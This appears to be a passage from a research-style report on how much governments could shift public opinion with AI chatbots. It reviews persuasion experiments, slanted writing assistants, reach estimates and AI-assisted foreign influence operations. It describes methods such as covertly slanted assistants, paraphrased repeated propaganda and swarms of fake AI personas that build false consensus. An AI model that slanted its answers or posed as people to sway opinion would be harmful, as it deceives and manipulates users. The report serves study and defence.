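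A government would be unlikely to put this warning on its own chatbot, but a newspaper, a teacher or a foreign broadcaster could pass it on. The participants read it just before the conversation, so it might have less effect on someone who heard it a month earlier and has since used the chatbot every day for recipes.

Knowing where a chatbot comes from seems to protect people less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 American adults that they would debate either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people trusted the supposedly Chinese model's honesty and good intentions less, but they changed their opinions about as much whichever model they thought they were talking to. The sample was fairly small, and the topics were government surveillance and whether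 social media makes people stupid. Americans might be more suspicious of a Chinese chatbot that argued for Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Still, a state that wants to persuade people abroad may not need to hide where its model was made.

### What a government could do without a leading model

Anyone with access to a model can make it more persuasive in some ways, such as by writing instructions, which commercial models mostly followed. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the four models argued for the assigned side in every conversation, and in the second only one conversation with Claude ended in a refusal to take sides. A foreign government could buy the same service, though the developer could cut off access if it noticed.

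Nobody can cut off a government's access to an open-weight model. The smallest Llama model in the large UK study had 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. On its own, it moved opinion by about six points. When a second model chose its replies, it moved opinion by about nine points, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues built the second model from GPT-4o, however, so this persuader was not entirely small or open. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations with people who rated their opinions before and after. A government could pay to collect this data and could probably train an open-weight model to choose the replies, but the researchers did not try this. The operator of a popular chatbot would have an advantage because it already has the conversations and would only need to add the ratings.

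Only a developer can do the pretraining and the main post-training of a leading model. Judging by these experiments, that control adds perhaps four to seven points per conversation. The small Llama, which anyone can download, had an effect of nine points, more than half the 13 to 16 points of the most persuasive leading models. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different issues and different participants.

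If both sides in a contest depend on the same AI, its supplier can tilt the result by choosing which positions the model will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of human persuaders. A government that controlled every major chatbot in a country could refuse its opponents this help. The opponents could still run a small open-weight model and keep more than half of the persuasive effect. They would find it much harder to match the official chatbots' audience, since people already open those chatbots every day for other reasons.

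## How much of that persuasion would reach a whole population?

A large audience for an official chatbot helps a government only if people discuss politics with it, or if using it for other things also changes their political views. The persuasion experiments can't show how often either would happen, because the researchers recruited and paid people to have political conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Most research on AI persuasion has measured only the second step.

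How many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times more persuasive than average. Chatbots seem to fit this pattern. The most persuasive leading models moved opinion two or three times as far as a small model that runs on a laptop. The share of people who will talk politics with a chatbot varies far more, from nearly everyone in a paid study to fewer than one in a hundred of those who see an advertisement.

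### What the researchers paid for

Researchers in the large UK experiments paid participants for their attention. Participants could leave early, but they had already set aside the time. They also accepted whatever subject they were given, including policies they might never have chosen to discuss.

Also, no party or newspaper was trying to answer what the chatbot had told participants, though they could have come across opposing views in ordinary life before the follow-up surveys. A government that held the same conversation with millions of people would give its opponents a reason to reply, if they were free to do so.

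After experiments on petitions and donations, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the hardest part of using AI to get people to act may be getting them to talk to it at all.

### Recruiting people with advertisements

Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran a small test of how hard it is to get people to chat with a bot, using advertisements on Meta's platforms. For $199.74 they got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 to anyone who took part, and got 102 conversations for about $264. Of the 8,253 people who saw the second advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

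Chen and colleagues converted these costs into a cost per persuaded voter using their own survey experiment on college fees for illegal immigrants. A conversation had raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points a month later. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting convert, the unpaid advertisements cost $74 per convert and the paid ones $53. Recruiting through Prolific, a paid-survey website, would cost $48. The researchers estimated that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter.

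Chatbots look cheaper in this comparison mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation would work as well in real life as in the survey, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect. The 1% was the lowest of 12 estimates by academics and campaign professionals. At the median estimate of 14%, a video advertisement would cost about $7 per convert. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, a convert recruited through the paid Meta advertisements would cost almost $380. The researchers did notice that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific.

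Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle than price. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to about half of American adults, or 130 million people, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is less than one vote for every 2,000 people who saw it. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes.

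A government that already runs a popular chatbot would not have to advertise, so its main expense would be computing. Computing cost about five cents per conversation in this test, or $1 per convert on the same optimistic assumptions. But the chatbot's users would still have to want to talk about politics.

### How people react to political chatbots

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom how they would feel if a political campaign contacted them. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The study randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and whether the purpose was to inform or to persuade.

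Participants were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the person, with average interest slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale. But they rated the chatbot less acceptable, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. People who already considered AI risky generally reacted more strongly.

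The open aim of persuading people caused a different kind of resentment, the feeling that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds. It raised this feeling by about 0.8 points in both countries, while using AI raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Combining AI with an open aim to persuade was no worse than the sum of the two separate effects, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected it to be. In the United Kingdom, the combined effect was smaller than that sum on several measures.

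These participants were reacting to an imagined contact, and the response to the Meta advertisements suggests that many people who say they might talk to a campaign would not do so. Disapproval may also do little to reduce the persuasive effect on people who do start a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Disapproval would then mostly harm the government's reputation. A chatbot could also reach some people whom canvassers can't, since British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to talking to the AI.

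Most of the resentment in this study depended on participants knowing who was contacting them and why. A government does not have to announce that its chatbot is meant to persuade, and people who ask a chatbot a question do not expect to be the target of a persuasion campaign.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The widest survey, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026), covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people used a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called it their main source. Use was highest among people who already followed the news closely. It was also higher on the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Many people who get news from chatbots therefore have other sources and firm opinions, which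 should make them harder to persuade than the average participant in an experiment. The young are a partial exception, since 17% of the youngest age group got news from chatbots, compared with 5% of the oldest.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so rarely, and 65% never did. Press Gazette, using Reuters Institute data, reports no rise in weekly use in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the growth may be mostly among occasional users.

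Fewer people use chatbots to decide how to vote. An October 2026 survey found that 8% of American adults were using them for information about that year's elections, mostly about candidates and issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is still about 20 million people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. In a poll of 1,000 American adults, 63% said they would not be comfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate (Verasight, 2026, *Views on AI in elections*).

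Chinese official statistics measure general use of generative AI. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using it by the middle of 2026, according to Zheng (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, notes that this total is an estimate. Neither account reports how many of these users ask AI about politics or whether they trust the answers.

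Chinese users of AI apps opened them 92.7 times a month on average, for a total of 183 minutes, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by TechNode (2026). That is about three visits a day of two minutes each. If 1.7% of those visits began with a political request, as in the WildChat conversations that Waight and colleagues analysed, the average user would raise politics about three times in two months. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups of users are very different. But a nine-minute political debate, like those in the UK experiments, would last longer than the average user spends on these apps in a day.

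Few people trust news from chatbots, but users trust it much more than non-users do. In the Digital News Report, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Trust and use were also more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people mostly choose to get news from a chatbot, while on social media they often come across it by accident. A government's chatbot might therefore have a smaller audience than a broadcaster, but one more willing to believe it. The figures could also mean that people who distrust chatbots never start using them, in which case a chatbot couldn't influence their opinions directly.

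However, users do not believe everything chatbots tell them. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes find inaccurate information there. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. This use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not very free. Someone there who doubts a newspaper and asks a controlled chatbot about it is relying on the same kind of authority that controls the newspaper.

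### Slant in everyday help

Most people may never debate politics with a chatbot, but many ask one to draft an essay, explain a news story or summarise a document. A government could have the model slant this help slightly in the government's favour. The slant would reach users without their choosing to discuss politics or feeling that they were the target of a campaign.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had a writing assistant, based on the now very old GPT-3, which the researchers had set to suggest sentence continuations that favoured one side. These participants argued for that side more often in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards it.

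Williams-Ceci and colleagues continued this work with more than 2,500 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), on subjects such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. Writing with the suggestions changed opinions more than reading them as a list, possibly because people partly persuade themselves when they present an argument as their own. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

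That last result differs from Orchinik and Rand's, in which a short warning roughly halved the effect of a political conversation with a chatbot. Perhaps a warning helps when a chatbot argues openly because people can recognise the arguments and discount them, while a suggested half-sentence gives them much less to argue with.

Knowing about AI seems to protect people only a little from a biased model's influence. Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. In one task they formed opinions on little-known political topics, and in another they divided a city's money between public services. People moved towards the model's side in both tasks, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who said they knew more about AI moved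 somewhat less, but the relationship was weak.

All three studies measured opinions within minutes, and participants did a political task because the researchers asked them to. A model has almost nothing to slant when someone asks for a recipe. The studies show that a model can persuade people while helping them with a task, but not how many political tasks ordinary people bring to an assistant or how a year of such help would affect their opinions.

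A slight slant could reach even more people through search engines. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults see AI summaries at least sometimes, five times the share who get news from chatbots that often. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns the summaries off for some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions. People are more likely to need an explanation of a background topic, such as a treaty, than of a breaking event, such as a fire. But the summaries are short, and no experiment described here measured how much a single slanted summary changes a reader's views.

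### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a government's chatbot has one political conversation with each of 30% of adults. Each conversation moves that person's opinion ten points towards the government on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the change remains after a month. The average shift across all adults after a month is then 0.30 × 10 × 0.40, or 1.2 points.

The ten points and the 40% come from the UK experiments with paid volunteers. In Chen and colleagues' study, the effect fell from 13 points to 5 after a month, so about 38% of it remained, close to the 40% in the UK experiments.

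The 30% is a guess, though it is close to some measures of how many people use AI at all, such as the 34% weekly use in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). In China, Doubao alone had 382 million monthly users, about 27% of the population. But these people were using AI for many purposes, including homework and holiday plans, and 30% is almost four times the share of Americans who asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections.

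The calculation also assumes that chatbots persuade ordinary users as much as they persuade paid survey participants. If chatbots lost the same share of their effect outside the survey as the median expert expected video advertisements to lose, the effect would fall from 1.2 points to 0.17. The experts were judging videos that people are forced to sit through, so the loss for chatbots could be larger or smaller.

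The assumptions in the table differ by market, except that 40% of the persuasive effect always remains after a month. The open market has two versions, and in both, 8% of adults ask chatbots about politics, as in the American survey. In the first, the government controls a chatbot used by half of these people, and the other chatbots are neutral. In the second, rival chatbots argue for opposite sides, and 60% of these people use the government's. In the closed market, half of all adults, roughly the share of Chinese people who use generative AI, use a single official assistant.

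| Case | Adults reached | Points per exposure | Average shift a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 10 | 1.2 |
| Open market, other chatbots neutral | 4% | 10 | 0.16 |
| Open market, rivals argue back | 4.8% against 3.2% | 10 each way | 0.06 |
| Closed market, one conversation | 50% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Closed market, one conversation every month | 50% | 10 | 3.3 |
| Closed market, slight slant every month | 50% | 1 | 0.3 |

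In the open market, the government gains almost nothing, even with every conversation as persuasive as in the laboratory. Few people ask about politics, some of them use another chatbot, and users who dislike the answers can switch. Opposing persuasion cancels most of the remaining effect. Real rivals would also reply through television, newspapers and friends, which the table leaves out.

The closed market is more like the experiments in one respect, because nobody there can easily rebut the chatbot. But its estimate also relies on the boldest guess about reach. Half of China's population uses at least one of the country's several large chatbots, but no survey cited here shows that half discusses politics with one every month. The one-point effect assumed for slight slant is also a guess. It would be too high for a user who only asks for recipes and may be too low for a student who writes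 history essays with the assistant every week.

A shift of one or two points would change more votes if more people were already close to the middle. If only young users shifted, the effect might matter more in later years than at the next election.

### Years of repetition

For the monthly cases, the table assumes that each exposure adds the full effect and that 60% of the remaining effect disappears every month. If each conversation adds ten points, then after many months a user would still have 4 points from the latest conversation when the next began, 1.6 from the one before, and so on, or about 6.7 points in all. Since half of the population uses the assistant, the average across the population is 3.3 points.

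Neither assumption is well supported. Opinion changes do not seem to fade at a steady rate. If they did, only about 1% of the effect would remain after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% remained when they followed people up after five to ten months.

If that remainder never faded, and each monthly conversation added as much as the first, ten years of conversations would move a user about 180 points on a 100-point scale. This is impossible, so repeated conversations must eventually have less effect, at the latest when users reach the end of the scale. The effect may shrink sooner if users get bored, learn the assistant's habits or stop asking about politics. Nobody has measured how soon this happens with chatbots.

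The uncertainty is greatest for slight slant. If it shifts the people it reaches by one point a month and the effect fades quickly, the average shift is the 0.3 points in the table, however long the government continues. If the effect never fades, the average shift would be 30 points after five years with the same reach. The experiments on single conversations can't rule out most of the range between these figures.

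Research on older media does not settle how long persuasion lasts. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that academics and commentators have generally accepted both that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and that they build up over many. In Germany, a change of message quickly undid the effect of radio, while the effect of schooling lasted for decades. An assistant's influence may likewise last longer on a child who uses it for every lesson than on an adult who occasionally asks it about the news.

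Researchers could get a better answer by randomly assigning volunteers to use either a slightly slanted assistant or a neutral one for a year. The Beijing students used their free VPN for 18 months, so an experiment of that length is practical. It would be harder to justify, because the volunteers could not know which assistant they had, and some of the change in their views might remain after the researchers told them.

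## Has AI made foreign influence operations more effective?

A government can rarely choose which chatbot people in another country use, but it can use a language model to write some of what they read on social media and news sites. It can do this as part of an influence operation, an organised campaign to sway public opinion, often with a hidden sponsor. Such campaigns are much older than language models, and the evidence suggests they were not very effective without AI.

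### The Russian campaign of 2016

During the 2016 American presidential election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media, mostly to help Donald Trump. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) looked for effects on 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov surveyed their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these users followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter later identified as Russian.

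An estimated 32 million American users could have seen at least one Russian post. But among the study's participants, 1% accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

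Participants with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move measurably closer to Trump on eight issues, such as the border wall, or come to see the candidates as further apart. They were also no more likely to switch their vote to him. The best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

This rules out a large effect on votes but not a small one that could matter in a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points and Michigan by less, though Hillary Clinton would have had to win several such states to change the outcome. The result is also less certain than a sample of 1,496 suggests, because exposure was concentrated among 1% of the sample, or about 15 people. By the study's counts, each of them had an average of about 140 Russian posts a day in their feed. They almost certainly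 didn't read them all, and the researchers could tell only which posts people might have seen.

The study was also observational. Comparing people with their own earlier views controls for some differences between them, but people whose views are already changing may follow different accounts. The study covered only Twitter, so it can't measure the effect of Russian posts on Facebook or of hacked and leaked documents.

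### Cheaper text and more convincing text

AI could improve on such a campaign by making text cheaper, by making it more convincing, or by holding conversations with individual people.

Writing text for influence operations used to take a lot of labour. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at the campaign's height, or about two and a half per person. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a leading model could write a thousand posts of 100 tokens for $2.50. But the staff also invented personas and ran 470 pages, accounts and groups, which a program that only writes text would not have done.

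More text would probably not have helped Russia much in 2016 either. A few users already had more Russian posts in their feeds than they could read, while most users had none in any given week of the last month before the election.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real covert propaganda with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to make the same points. Among Americans who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles were therefore almost as persuasive as the originals, and newer models may well do better.

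Both texts had far larger effects than any Eady and colleagues could detect on Twitter. One reason is that everyone in the survey saw a whole article and answered immediately afterwards. The claims may also have been less familiar than the choice between Trump and Clinton.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, before and after it adopted AI. The site published invented stories, such as one that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that story on social media. The site also published a steady supply of ordinary news to look genuine.

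Until September 2023 the operators copied most of this news word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because they sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. One article included a note that the text favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light, as instructed.

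| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mix of topics within an article (higher is broader) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness to survey participants | Slightly higher | No significant difference |
| Credibility of the site to survey participants | Same | Same |

The last two rows come from a survey of 880 Americans, who each read articles about the war in Ukraine from one of the two periods. AI let the operators publish many more articles without making them worse, though it did not make them more persuasive. It also let the operators use mainstream sources such as Fox News, because the model could add the slant that the original articles lacked.

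Cheaper writing can't fully explain the increase in output, because DC Weekly had previously copied articles rather than paying writers, and copying also costs almost nothing. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, which may have sped up selection, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation. The measure of breadth is an average over individual articles, so it could rise because each article mixed more subjects, even if the site as a whole covered no more than before.

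The study doesn't show that more people read DC Weekly or believed it. The AI-written news mostly provided a credible setting for a small number of invented stories, and beyond a certain point more of it would add little. AI may have helped the operators more when they had to start again. After the BBC and Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the campaign quickly set up several similar sites.

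### What exposed campaigns did with AI

Outsiders know about later campaigns mostly from the companies whose models the operators used. In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

A Russian campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Local people, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, were hired to write much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

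According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5 on a six-level scale that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at that level. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create material for the public.

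The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. They also used it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The same people with the same model therefore did much better placing articles in outlets that already had an audience than trying to attract one themselves.

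Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Two other cases from 2026 were less successful:

- Russian operators promoted an "expert community", supposedly based in Israel, that published an index flattering to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concludes that it seems to have reached relatively small audiences. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site's expert profiles, 34 were copied from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.
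- A campaign from China tried to exploit American worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own activity.

These results fit what Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024. He said AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

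Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe more ambitious plans. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who drew attention to the documents in August 2025, said the plans were for a system that would collect data on individuals, produce messages tailored to them, and post the messages from realistic fake accounts. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had also gathered information on American politicians, including members of Congress. The company denied the researchers' account. Even if the documents are accurate, they show what GoLaxy wanted to do and sell, but not how many people read such messages or whether anyone changed their mind.

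### Reach, engagement and belief

Reach is the number of people who could have seen a message, and engagement is how often they liked it, shared it or replied. Neither measures what they believed afterwards. Eady and colleagues cite Twitter's 2016 figures of 288 million views of Russian posts in ten weeks and 1.4 million interactions with them, or about one for every 200 views, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same accounts. Their own study, which had limitations, detected no effect on beliefs.

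Engagement can overstate or understate an operation's influence. Some likes come from other fake accounts, and some replies come from people who are angry about the message. An official denial shows that a claim reached officials, and may spread it to people who had missed it. OpenAI can see what its customers ask for and look up how posts performed, but it can't tell from this what readers thought.

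The Russian operators' reports to their superior are worse evidence still, because people who want their budget renewed have every reason to exaggerate.

Propaganda may also work without changing beliefs. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study by Clemson University researchers, two of whom also worked on the DC Weekly paper. The study followed invented stories about Zelensky from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Someone who searches for a story may doubt it, but Russia could still benefit if Americans spend a week discussing whether Zelensky is corrupt. The Chinese government benefits in a similar way from cheerful posts that draw attention away from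 a protest.

A campaign can also have an effect by being discovered. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which fed doubts about whether the election was legitimate. If so, loud warnings about AI propaganda could help propagandists by raising similar doubts.

The exposed campaigns are probably not typical. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes the reports of technology companies and independent monitors as a glimpse of foreign tactics. OpenAI finds operators who use its models and make mistakes, so its reports may miss the more careful ones. But a campaign that spreads widely attracts investigators, so the most successful ones may be easier to find. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it looks better if it stopped a campaign before it did much harm. Some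 of these biases would make foreign campaigns look less effective than they are and others more effective, and nobody knows which is strongest. A hidden campaign that reached tens of millions of people seems unlikely, because it would leave so many public posts, but a small one aimed at a few hundred officials or journalists could easily go unnoticed.

### AI personas that talk to people

None of these campaigns depended on long conversations with individual readers. AI might add most in such conversations, since chatbots moved opinions by around ten points in experiments, but the researchers had to pay people to take part. Fake members of an online community would not have to recruit anyone, because they could join discussions people were already having.

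In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warned that governments and others could soon run thousands of such personas at once. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm could map who talks to whom, find a receptive community and spend months becoming part of it. It could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever got the best response.

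The harm Schroeder and colleagues stress most is false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think. If twenty members of a gardening forum separately mention that they no longer support the government, a reader may treat this as twenty independent pieces of evidence, even though one operator controls all twenty accounts.

Influence campaigns already try to make claims more believable by posting the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that repeating a claim makes it seem truer, and that AI could make this tactic more effective by paraphrasing the message. Rewording would also make the accounts harder to catch, since platforms mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

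Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. Platforms have some reason to act because they would lose money if users left in disgust, and people may retreat to smaller groups or to news outlets they trust. They also cite the 2016 study, but attribute part of the weak result to human staff being expensive and slow, limits that AI could remove. This explanation is plausible for testing messages and keeping up friendships, but it is less clear that speed would have spread the Russian posts beyond committed Republicans.

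Simon and Altay published the main sceptical case, *Don't Panic Yet*, in July 2025, six months before the *Science* article, so it is not a direct reply, but much of it still applies. *Don't Panic Yet* points out that the 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and any foreign persona has to compete with all that campaigning for voters' attention. In one large experiment, removing political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. Simon and Altay conclude that politicians' willingness to lie mattered much more in recent elections than AI did.

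Advertisements are a poor guide to how well a friend can persuade, however, because people know who paid for an advertisement and can discount it, while a persona that has given good advice about tomatoes for a year has earned some trust. The evidence from advertising therefore doesn't settle whether swarms would work, and neither do the chatbot experiments. The answer depends on how many real people a persona can befriend before a platform removes it, and how much it then changes their views. There are no good figures for either.

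Swarms of this kind may not exist yet. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were operating at scale. It says operations in the near future are more likely to combine a high volume of AI content with people's local knowledge and credibility. The Russian centre in Latin America, with its unwitting local researchers, was already somewhat like this.

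There is little evidence that foreign influence operations changed votes in recent elections. Moldovan authorities accused Russia of spreading disinformation and buying votes before the September 2025 parliamentary election, but the pro-European governing party kept its majority. The campaign did not swing the election, but it may have had a smaller effect, because nobody knows how the party would have done without it.

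On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links it to Russia. The article reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, and argues that a chatbot gives such a story more credibility than any social media post could. This seems right for people who ask a chatbot about the story and get a bad answer, but it doesn't show how many voters did.

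DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

### Access to a model is enough

The campaigns OpenAI exposed did not require control over a language model. The Russian and Iranian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and an operator who loses an account can switch to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operator the company had banned in 2024 was linked to a campaign Anthropic later found on its own models.

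A commentary published by O'Reilly points out that a model running on the operators' own hardware leaves no log for a company to inspect. Investigators would have to detect the campaign from its posts and accounts. Even small open-weight models write fluent propaganda, so an operator's main needs are credible accounts, local helpers and an audience.

Controlling a language model would make more difference if people abroad used the government's own chatbot, because the government could then put its message directly into the answers they receive. Otherwise, an operator has to hope that someone else's chatbot repeats the message, as happened in Texas, or flood the web with text for models to find.

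Controlling a popular model also helps with defence. OpenAI could read what the Russian operators told their superior because they had typed it into ChatGPT. A government with access to such records could secretly learn a rival's plans for as long as the rival kept using the model.
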